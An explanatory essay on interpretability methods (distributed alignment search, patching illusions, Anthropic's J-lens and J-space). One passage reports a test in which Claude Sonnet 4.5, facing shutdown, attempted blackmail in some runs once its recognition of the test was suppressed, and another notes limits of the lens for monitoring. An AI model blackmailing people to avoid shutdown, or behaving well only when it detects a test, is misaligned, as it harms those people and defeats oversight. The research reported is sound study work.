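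Their simplest example is a network that determines whether two statements, $p$ and $q$, are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it has two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

The network outputs "true" if $o$ is positive, which happens only when $p$ and $q$ are both 1. The hypothesis is that the network keeps $p$ and $q$ as separate variables and then combines them.

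To test whether $h_1$ represents $p$, a researcher can use an interchange intervention, which is activation patching combined with a prediction from the algorithm. The base input is $(0,1)$ and the source input is $(1,1)$. In the algorithm, replacing the base's $p$ with the source's makes the answer true. Replacing $h_1$ in the network the same way gives $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, so the answer stays false, which shows that $h_1$ does not represent $p$.

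Rotating the two neurons by 20 degrees solves the problem:

$$y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2 = p, \qquad y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2 = q$$

If the researcher replaces $y_1$ instead and rotates back, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. The output is then 0.08 and the answer is true, as the algorithm predicts. The network does keep $p$ as a separate variable, but along a direction that isn't aligned with either neuron.

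In a larger layer, $R$ is a rotation matrix and $P$ selects the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable. The intervention replaces the base activation with

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^\top\big((I-P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and learns $R$ by gradient descent, so that the network's answers after the intervention match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

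The researcher still has to decide where to look and how many coordinates to give each variable. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each candidate number of coordinates and keeps the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns the number of coordinates along with the rotation.

### A perfect score and what it can hide

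Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on a task about pairs of objects. The answer is true if both pairs match, as in (A, A, B, B), or if neither does, as in (A, B, C, D). A natural algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. In the first hidden layer, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 1.00 for this algorithm. A search over groups of whole neurons reached 0.60, and the whole-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. The 1.00 is the best of three runs, measured on the training data, so it may overstate the method's accuracy.

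They also tested whether the subspace for "the left pair matches" merely stored the objects. If it did, a further rotation should have recovered the first object's identity, but accuracy stayed near 0.50, which is chance. The network apparently represented the relation itself.

The result was different for BERT, a language model that Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS again reached an accuracy of 1.00, this time for a variable that represents whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation split this subspace into two parts that held the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. The subspace contained enough information to determine entailment, and swapping it had the predicted effect, even though the model may have computed entailment only later. If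 so, labeling this subspace "entailment" in a circuit would place that computation too early.

### A patch that works through an unused pathway

A successful intervention can be misleading in another way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace can change the output as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace to carry the variable. Their toy network copies a number $x$ from input to output through three hidden numbers:

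$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal. The output ignores $h_1$, although $h_1$ varies with the input. By contrast, $h_2$ is dormant, since it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Here is what happens when we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

| Direction patched | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
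| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ in equal parts | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two inputs differ along the patched direction because $h_1$ differs. But the patch moves the hidden state along the whole direction, so it also changes $h_2$, which changes the output. The result looks exactly like a successful patch of $h_3$, even though $h_3$ still has its old value.

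In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on what it writes. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the indirect-object task to look for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first. They searched the MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0), which earlier research had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream just after that layer.

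To test each direction, they removed the part that doesn't affect later computation and patched along the rest. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later computation, so there they kept only the part that affects the queries of the three name mover heads. The table shows how much each patch reduced the margin between the right and wrong names, with the share of answers that changed to the wrong name in brackets. A reduction of 100% means that the margin disappears.

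| What the patch replaces | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Everything at that location | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared without the ignored part, and replacing all the neurons slightly increased the margin.

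Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on what the MLP has learned. They expect such directions in any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream, whether or not the block takes part in the task.

The same thing can happen with facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by patching one direction in an MLP, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of that direction. They showed that such patches are closely related to a method that edits facts by making a small change to an MLP's weights. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found that the method works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

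### Unused, or used twice with opposite signs?

One could also describe the toy network as carrying $x$ along two further directions, $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$, whose effects always cancel. Patching along the first raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5, patching along the second lowers it by 4, to −3, and patching both changes nothing. On this view, a circuit that leaves out both directions has missed two influences of equal size.

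Makelov and colleagues consider this possible in principle but unlikely in GPT-2, because it would require almost exact cancellation in block after block. The random-weights result also counts against it, since training can't have arranged a cancellation among random weights. But they admit that their view depends on heads and MLP blocks being the right units. In the toy network, one can rotate the hidden numbers so that the misleading direction takes the place of $h_3$.

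Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as discoveries about distributed representations. They applied the same test to $h_3$, the direction everyone agrees is correct. Part of this direction also has no effect on the output, since raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They calculated that removing this part makes the patch change the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

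The 80% loss occurs because the remaining direction wasn't rescaled to length 1, which is normally done before patching along it. Rescaling gives an output of 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues think it would make the loss larger. The misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, and otherwise keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct direction. So the test can't identify the correct direction in this network, though for a simpler reason than Wu and colleagues give. The network has a single output, which depends on only one direction in the hidden space, and rescaling turns every remaining direction into that one. The test can still separate the two cases in GPT-2 because its MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

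Allowing only hidden states that some input could produce would rule out the correct patch as well as misleading ones. The correct patch gives (1, 0, 5), but $h_1$ and $h_3$ are always equal in normal operation. Most patches of a single component likewise combine values that no input produces together.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They treat an accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, compared with about 85% in their own study of Alpaca, a larger language model. The average margin in the indirect-object task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing it by 46.7% leaves odds of roughly 6.5 to 1, so the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that a shift of this size still matters when several components of a circuit contribute to the same signal, since three such components together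 would reverse the answer.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so DAS only had to find a way to output the source's answer. Wu and colleagues point out that nearly any model could match such a trivial algorithm. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

Both sides agree that the variable can be found in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS there because no earlier component can bypass the stream.

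### Name position across the heads of one layer

Wu and colleagues also traced where the name-position variable comes from. At the last token, a single direction had an IIA of 11% in the stream entering layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention block, and about 70% in the stream afterwards. They searched each of the layer's twelve heads separately and got 0% every time. The two heads that mattered most, which earlier research had also identified, reached less than 20% together. IIA kept rising as they added heads, and they concluded that every head in the layer is needed to carry all the information.

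A head can carry information even if patching it alone gives an accuracy of 0%. If the margin is 3.5 and patching each of four heads reduces it by 1, the answer changes only when all four are patched together. Reporting the change in the margin alongside accuracy would show whether the other ten heads each contribute a little or contribute nothing until they act together.

Both possibilities are a problem for a circuit whose nodes are heads, because a search that counts changed answers would find none of these heads on its own. Here the variable is spread across components, but it is still simple to describe because one direction in the stream represents it.

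### With unrestricted maps, any algorithm fits

A rotation can only find variables that lie along straight directions, but models represent some variables along curves. Geiger and colleagues note that their definitions would also work with other invertible functions, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS in this more general form.

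Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that removing the restriction makes the method uninformative. They proved under fairly weak assumptions that, for any network and any algorithm, some invertible map matches the two perfectly. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different hidden activations, and that the later layers can produce each possible output, given the right hidden activation.

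For example, suppose a network again determines whether $p$ and $q$ are both true. Its hidden layer is at one of four points, A to D, and the later layers answer "true" only at D. One algorithm stores $p$ and $q$ separately. Another first checks whether $p$ and $q$ are the same, then answers "true" if they are and $p$ is true.

| $p$, $q$ | Hidden point | Variables in the algorithm with $p$ and $q$ | Variables in the algorithm with "same" and $p$ |
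|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | A | false, false | true, false |
| false, true | B | false, true | false, false |
| true, false | C | true, false | false, true |
| true, true | D | true, true | true, true |

An unrestricted map can work as a lookup table. To set "same" to true at point C, it looks up C's values, "false, true", changes them to "true, true", and returns the matching point, D. The network then outputs "true", as predicted. Every other intervention also produces the predicted output, for both algorithms, wherever the four points lie. The map itself separates the variables, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the network does.

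A rotation has much less freedom. Suppose the points form a square, with $p$ changing along one side and $q$ along the other. Changing "same" from true to false means moving from A to B when $p$ is false, but from D to C when $p$ is true. These moves are in opposite directions, so no single direction represents "same". A rotation can therefore exactly match only the algorithm that uses $p$ and $q$.

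Sutter and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the theorem. Geiger and colleagues had found that the first layer was easier to match than later ones on the task with pairs of objects, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps. Nonlinear maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on randomly initialised networks. In the indirect-object task, nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised language models. They also matched the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task even after training.

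The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, but using only linear maps assumes that the model stores information linearly. A rotation may fail because the variable is absent or stored nonlinearly, while a more flexible map may succeed by computing the variable itself. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They found that simpler maps were enough for language models as training progressed, which suggests comparing a trained model with a randomly initialized one under the same kind of map. If both score 100%, the result isn't evidence that a circuit has left out the variable.

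It is useful to compare results with random networks even when the map is linear. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS failed in small random networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. Makelov and colleagues also used a linear search to find their direction in a random MLP.

### Many explanations for one small network

The same network can also have several explanations under the stricter rules researchers already use. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

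They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them, as most circuit research does. Many different subnetworks reproduced XOR without error when run alone, and even a single subnetwork had several interpretations consistent with its neurons' activations. They then started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched it, as DAS does. They tried only two algorithms, and each matched perfectly in more than one place.

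Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of the same thing if they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues ruled out these differences by fixing the behaviour to explain and the method of simplifying. They still found conflicting explanations, which either give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

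These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four combinations of true and false inputs, so only a few tests are available to distinguish the explanations. A language model allows many more tests, but it also has far more places where a second explanation might fit. Li and Subramani's two discovery methods gave very different circuits for the same task in models with billions of parameters, but neither method is exact, so the circuits may not both be valid.

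### When a second explanation reveals a gap

A second valid explanation shows that the first is incomplete only if the two predict different results for some intervention on the full network. Suppose two circuits with no neurons in common each compute XOR perfectly when run alone. If removing one from the full network leaves the answers unchanged, another part of the network can also compute XOR, and an explanation limited to the removed circuit is incomplete. If the answers become wrong, the other circuit works only in isolation and may not compute XOR in the intact network.

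Two interpretations of the same neurons are less of a concern, because they don't disagree about which parts matter. But an interpretation can pass every test and still leave something out if the tests are coarse. XOR can be computed with two neurons:

$$h_1 = p + q, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1), \qquad o = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The answer is true if $o$ exceeds 0.5. If we interpret $h_1$ as "at least one is true" and $h_2$ as "both are true", we predict the answer correctly after every swap. But when we replace $h_1$ for the input $(1,0)$ with its value for $(1,1)$, the output doubles from 1 to 2. Under our interpretation it shouldn't change, because at least one statement is true for both inputs. The interpretation is therefore complete for true-or-false answers but misses an effect on the size of the output. In a language model, that effect would change the probabilities.

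The example from GPT-2's MLP is harder to classify. Patching the learned direction changes the margin between the names, and no circuit without that MLP can account for the change. But replacing all the MLP's neurons at once has almost no effect, and the patch would work as well with random weights as with trained ones. It is therefore more reasonable to describe the patch as creating a new route than as uncovering one that the circuit missed. Shi and colleagues reserve the strongest claims about a feature for cases where researchers have changed it and measured the effect on behaviour. The GPT-2 example shows why that effect should also agree with the effect of replacing the whole component.

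Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. One option they discuss is to require only that it predict the network's behaviour or let researchers control it. Any explanation that correctly predicts the effect of an edit may be enough for someone who wants to edit the network, but showing that the network has no other route to an answer also requires a test of necessity, such as the kill test.

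## Concepts that many components read at once

In GPT-2 small, many heads in one layer write the position of a name along a single direction of the residual stream. Many components can also read from a single direction. If a model represents that a text is about France, hundreds of later heads and neurons may each use that information slightly. Each edge from "France" to one of these components would then be weak, even if their combined effect determined the answer.

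The most detailed evidence for such concepts comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory in which a small shared store passes its contents to many specialised processes in the brain. Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for directions in the stream that tend to make the model output a particular word whatever the prompt, rather than tracing how it handles one prompt.

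### The Jacobian lens

A small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ passes through all the remaining layers and alters the final stream at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For small changes this effect is linear, and a Jacobian matrix describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average the matrix over positions and over 1,000 short passages of general text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

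To read an activation $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual final steps, normalisation and the unembedding $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ corresponds to one token and is a direction in the residual stream, called that token's J-lens vector.

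Averaging the Jacobian over many passages separates a general disposition to say a word from how the model uses a concept on one prompt. Suppose that on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening a "spider" direction raises the logit of "8" by 2 and hardly affects the logit of "spider". A Jacobian from this prompt alone would link the direction to "8". But if only one passage in a thousand asks about a spider's legs, that effect adds just 0.002 to the average. If the direction also raises the logit of "spider" by 0.5 in one passage out of ten, that adds 0.05, so the lens links the direction to "spider". Averaging also cancels effects that raise a word's logit in some contexts and lower it in others.

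By default, the lens also includes the effects of changing where later heads attend, which an attribution graph excludes. Freezing the attention patterns made little difference to how well the lens recovered concepts.

Two older methods produce similar lists of words. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, which is equivalent to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. The tuned lens uses a map trained at each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output best of the three, and the J-lens predicts it worst through most of the network. But when Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for an unspoken intermediate step, such as "spider", the output changed about twice as much with the J-lens direction as with either alternative. The tuned lens tends to produce the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

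### How much of the stream it covers

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can together span the whole stream, and one could write any activation as a sum of enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that need only a few:

$$\mathcal{J}_k = \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i \;:\; |S| = k,\; c_i \ge 0 \Big\}$$

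where $v_i$ is the J-lens vector for token $i$ and $k$ is usually at most 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and a search that adds one vector at a time finds it approximately. Since the vectors overlap, the choice of vectors isn't unique.

Some of the fit comes from chance. In a stream of 5,000 dimensions, the best 25 out of 100,000 random directions would account for about 7% of the squared length of a random vector. Gurnee and colleagues compared J-lens vectors with equally many random directions, and stopped adding vectors when the next one improved the reconstruction by less than a random one would. The typical number of vectors was close to zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in the middle layers (roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network). The J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the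 random directions explained.

Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because the model seems to represent a category by activating many of its members together. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present in the lens at any point, and only one or two at a single layer. When the list contained only animals, nearly all of its 80 words appeared in the lens after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. Once the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

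### Small variance, large effect

As with reconstruction errors, a small share of the variance can have a large effect if it lies in a direction that later layers respond to. In an activation of length 1, a component with 7% of the variance has length 0.26, and the remainder has length 0.96. If the gradient of an output score has a cosine of 0.5 with the small component and 0.02 with the remainder, the small component has about seven times the effect of the remainder on the score.

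Gurnee and colleagues tested whether something like this happens by exchanging concepts. Let the columns of $V$ be the J-lens vectors for two tokens, such as "spider" and "ant". The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ gives the activation's coordinates along the two vectors, allowing for their overlap, and $\sigma$ exchanges these coordinates:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^\dagger h$$

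The swap leaves everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged. On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 prompts that require one unstated step, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Exchanging the intermediate concepts worked about 17% earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" vector simply contained some of the vector for "8", the exchange would insert the answer directly, and both exchanges should work at the same depth.

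To compare the J-space with the rest of the stream, they built a separate representation of each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens. They divided it into a J-space component, with roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder:

| What they exchanged (90 prompts) | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the average | 61% |
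| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The last row indicates that most of the remainder's large effect in the third row arises because later layers use the remainder to write the concept into the J-space. Similarly, much of the effect of dictionary errors in Gemma-2-2B seemed to pass through features a few layers later.

In a related experiment, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the J-space component put the substitute among the five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at equal strength. Part of that difference is unsurprising, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The experiment with unspoken steps is stronger evidence, because the concept that changes isn't the word the model outputs.

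### Measuring the number of readers

A large effect could still come from one component that reads the concept very strongly. To test whether different computations share the same representation, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in the same way on several prompts. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Separate copies of the country for each type of question would not explain why the same swap changed all three answers.

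The overall result was weaker. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 exchanges gave the expected answer, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, the exchanges worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none for numbers. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of them may not match the vectors for number tokens.

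The weights provide more direct evidence of many readers. For a direction $v$ of length 1 at layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP block responds, relative to random directions $u$ of the same length:

$$\mathrm{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\rVert}{\mathrm{median}_u\,\lVert \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u)\rVert}$$

The gain of J-lens vectors was near 1 in the early layers, rose to roughly 10 in the middle ones and fell again at the end. The directions that individual MLP neurons write along had a gain near 1 throughout. The measurement feeds one isolated direction into the block, so the block could respond differently when that direction is part of a real activation.

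A gain of 10 could come from one strong reader or many weak ones. To tell these apart, Gurnee and colleagues sorted the features of a sparse autoencoder into six equal groups by how sharply the lens links each feature to a few words. For each neuron, they then found which group contained the feature most similar to its input weights. If every group were equally likely to contain the closest match, each would get about 17% of the neurons. In the early part of the middle layers, the group most sharply linked to a few words got up to 42%, while the least sharply linked group got 6%.

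Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that J-space patterns connect to more components than ordinary patterns do, "by a factor of about a hundred" in some parts of the network. This factor refers to the number of connections, so it doesn't conflict with a tenfold gain.

### Heads that relay concepts

Attention heads can spread a concept to other positions. Gurnee and colleagues scored each head's OV part on how much it amplifies J-lens vectors and on whether each vector still resembles itself more than the other vectors after the head copies it. They ranked the heads on both measures, judged each head by its worse rank, and selected the best 1% of heads in the middle layers. They set these heads' outputs to zero.

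In one test, researchers added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read a question about whether anyone had planted a thought in its activations. They measured how often the model later named the right concept. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen attention heads from the same layers.

| Measurement | Relay heads removed | Random heads removed |
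|---|---|---|
| Reports of the added concept (0.54 with all heads) | 0.09 | slightly above 0.54 |
| Top 25 lens words that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions in ordinary text where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |

Relay heads are therefore easy to overlook in a search based on ordinary next-token predictions, since removing all of them changes only one prediction in twenty. Removing them has a much larger effect on the reporting task, so a search based on that task could find them more easily. Patching the heads one at a time could still miss them if several carry the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues removed them only as a group, so their results don't show whether this happens.

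The J-space is less closely connected to the heads' QK weights than to their OV weights. An attribution graph with frozen attention should therefore retain much of how these concepts move between positions, but it would still omit their influence on attention.

### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. They removed the stream's projection onto the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, across a range of layers. They spared the vectors for the words the intact model was most likely to output next, so the damage would come from losing intermediate steps rather than from blocking the answer. Light, medium and heavy versions differed in how many layers they covered.

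Under heavy ablation, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to near zero. Performance stayed near normal on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and extracting answers from a passage. On summarisation, translation, analogies and sonnets, it fell below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. On school mathematics problems, performance fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

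The effect on ordinary text was small at most positions but larger where a prediction depended on something the model had inferred about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. In these cases the model continued fluently but gave a more generic answer. An average over ordinary text would therefore understate how much the J-space matters.

A narrower ablation affected a rare behaviour, blackmail. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens readouts included "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. Removing the vectors for these and similar words reduced how often the model called the scenario a test from 71% of responses to 3%. With the vectors removed, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none of 180 before. Most runs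 still ended in a refusal on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one of the causes of its good behaviour.

### Concepts that are present but unused

The lens can also show a concept that the current task doesn't use. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, then replaced the J-lens vector for the passage's language with another language's vector. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected when the passage switched to French partway through. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, though only some of them depended on it.

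For line lengths, by contrast, the lens contained almost no numbers when the model continued a text and broke its lines at the right width. When asked how long a line was, the model output "46", and numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing all lens numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but had no effect on where the model broke lines. The model must have represented the width in both cases, but it used the J-space only for the explicit question.

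Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that the model can still do under these interventions automatic, and those it can't flexible. They suggest that automatic processing could be defined as whatever doesn't need the J-space, but then it would be circular to say that the model can still do a task because the task is automatic. The everyday sense of "automatic" also fits imperfectly, because the interventions impaired recalling answers to trivia questions but not answering multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

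### A graph made of J-lens vectors

Gurnee and colleagues compare the lens with attribution graphs only briefly. A graph can identify which earlier features caused an output on one prompt, while the lens shows which words an activation generally makes the model more likely to say. But they also combined the two in an attribution graph whose nodes are J-lens vectors. A remainder node at each layer and position holds everything else, like an error node. They froze attention and normalisation, as in earlier graphs, but calculated the edges with gradients through the original MLP blocks.

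Most of the influence on the output passed through remainder nodes, and the graphs were much less complete than those built from trained dictionaries. The J-lens vectors are easy to read because each one corresponds to a word, but they can't replace a trained dictionary for explaining the whole computation.

For the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", the graph contained nodes for the intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49. The node for 42 received input from the node for 21 and from one for "doubled". The edge from "doubled" was relatively weak, yet replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is $21 \times 3 + 7$. Other replacements support the order of steps. Replacing 42 with 63 also made 70 much more likely, and replacing 21 with 63 made 133, which is $63 \times 2 + 7$, much more likely.

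If many components read "doubled" and each passed on a little of its influence, one would expect a weak edge with a strong effect. The experiment doesn't establish that this happened. The exchange covered every position and the upper half of the layers, so it could have acted through many routes besides that edge. It could also have changed attention, which the graph holds fixed, and it was much larger than the infinitesimal change a gradient describes. Gurnee and colleagues don't separate these explanations.

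### What broadcasting would do to a pruned graph

Pruning would probably hide much of how a widely read concept affects the output, though this is an inference from how attribution graphs work. Suppose a "France" feature accounts for 10% of the total influence on an output, through 100 later features that account for 0.1% each. Pruning would keep "France" but probably remove those 100 features, leaving few visible routes from "France" to the output. In the acronym example of Ameisen and colleagues, the 55 nodes that survived pruning each accounted for about 1.5% of the total on average.

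How often this happens depends on how the dictionary splits the computation into features. If the 100 readers all do the same thing, a good dictionary may replace them with a few features and produce strong edges. If each one does something different with "France", merging them would hide real differences. The tenfold gain can't distinguish these cases because it sums the response of a whole MLP block.

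The lens would still detect "France" in such a case, and an exchange could measure the concept's total effect without identifying the components that read it. But the lens wouldn't show which earlier component wrote the concept or which later ones used it, because it averages over prompts, and components may use the same direction differently in each one. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not yet found the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space. They used their graph to suggest how a computation might be organised, then tested the suggestion with exchanges. This is reasonable as long as the exchanges aren't treated as a substitute for a missing path.

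The model may also use one concept differently at different depths. The researchers gave it a sentence that implied France without naming it, and asked for a country that the sentence did not describe. Removing the "France" vector in the early part of the middle layers made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked which country the sentence described. Removing the vector in later layers made "France" less likely in both tasks. A lens readout of "France" would look much the same at both depths.

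### What the lens can't read

The lens has vectors only for single-token concepts, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for about 12,700 common words from the model's average activations just before each word would naturally appear. With these, exchanges worked about as well for multi-token words as for single-token words. But like the tuned lens, this version sometimes skipped the intermediate steps and showed the answer too early.

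A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one fact or to several. Researchers can't make sense of some readouts and can't tell whether they are noise or contain something meaningful.

In the first third of the layers, nearly all of the lens's readouts are noise. Either these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or they contain it in a form that the average Jacobian can't translate. An experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that the model's representation of a country changes at about this depth. When the researchers replaced the input embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, early activations shifted gradually with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the network, activations stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold.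 The earlier layers could still contain content that the lens fails to read.

These gaps limit the lens's use for monitoring. Gurnee and colleagues don't think the lens can detect every harmful plan, because a plan might have no single-token name, and a well-practised behaviour might not use the J-space.

### Commentary and replication

In an invited commentary for Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out that the J-space has no dedicated neurons. It consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else, so a circuit whose nodes are whole heads or MLP blocks can't separate J-space content from the rest.

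The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache raised two further criticisms while the paper was still in draft. They thought 25 concepts was suspiciously many for a store with limited capacity, and they asked for evidence that concepts enter it abruptly. Gurnee and colleagues added the experiments with word lists and mixed countries, which partly answer both points. Dehaene and Naccache also write that sparse concepts can share dimensions "without interference", but thresholds remove only some of the interference.

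In the same collection, Neel Nanda independently replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model, which is evidence that they aren't unique to Claude. Anthropic has released code for the lens, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open models.

*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "Spiders" was the top word at layers 22 to 24, followed by words for body parts such as "legs". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. This reproduces the reading of an unspoken step on a much smaller model, but the example doesn't include an exchange, so it can't show whether the model used "spider" to reach its answer.

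## Traits and dispositions spread across positions and layers

A concept such as "France" can enter the J-space at one point in a text and disappear a few words later. Traits such as flattery, recklessness or a fondness for owls can last a whole conversation, with no single word at which they take effect. If a lasting shift in the residual stream produces such a trait, a graph of the steps behind one token may show little of it.

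### Many positions or many directions

Suppose a trait shifts the stream at position $t$ by a vector $\delta_t$. If all the shifts lie along one direction $v$, then

$$\delta_t = c_t\, v$$

and the trait takes only one number per position to describe, even if it is present at every position. It is made of many directions only if the shifts need several different vectors. The same goes for layers. What a component writes stays in the stream, so a trait can be present in thirty layers after a single write.

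Even if a trait has one direction and a single dictionary feature, an attribution graph could lose it because the graph has a separate node for the feature at each position. If a "reckless" feature is active at 60 positions and each node has 0.2% of the influence on the output, the nodes together have 12%, yet pruning could remove them all. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens, usually with similar edges. Summing a feature's influence across positions before pruning would prevent this kind of loss.

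### Persona vectors

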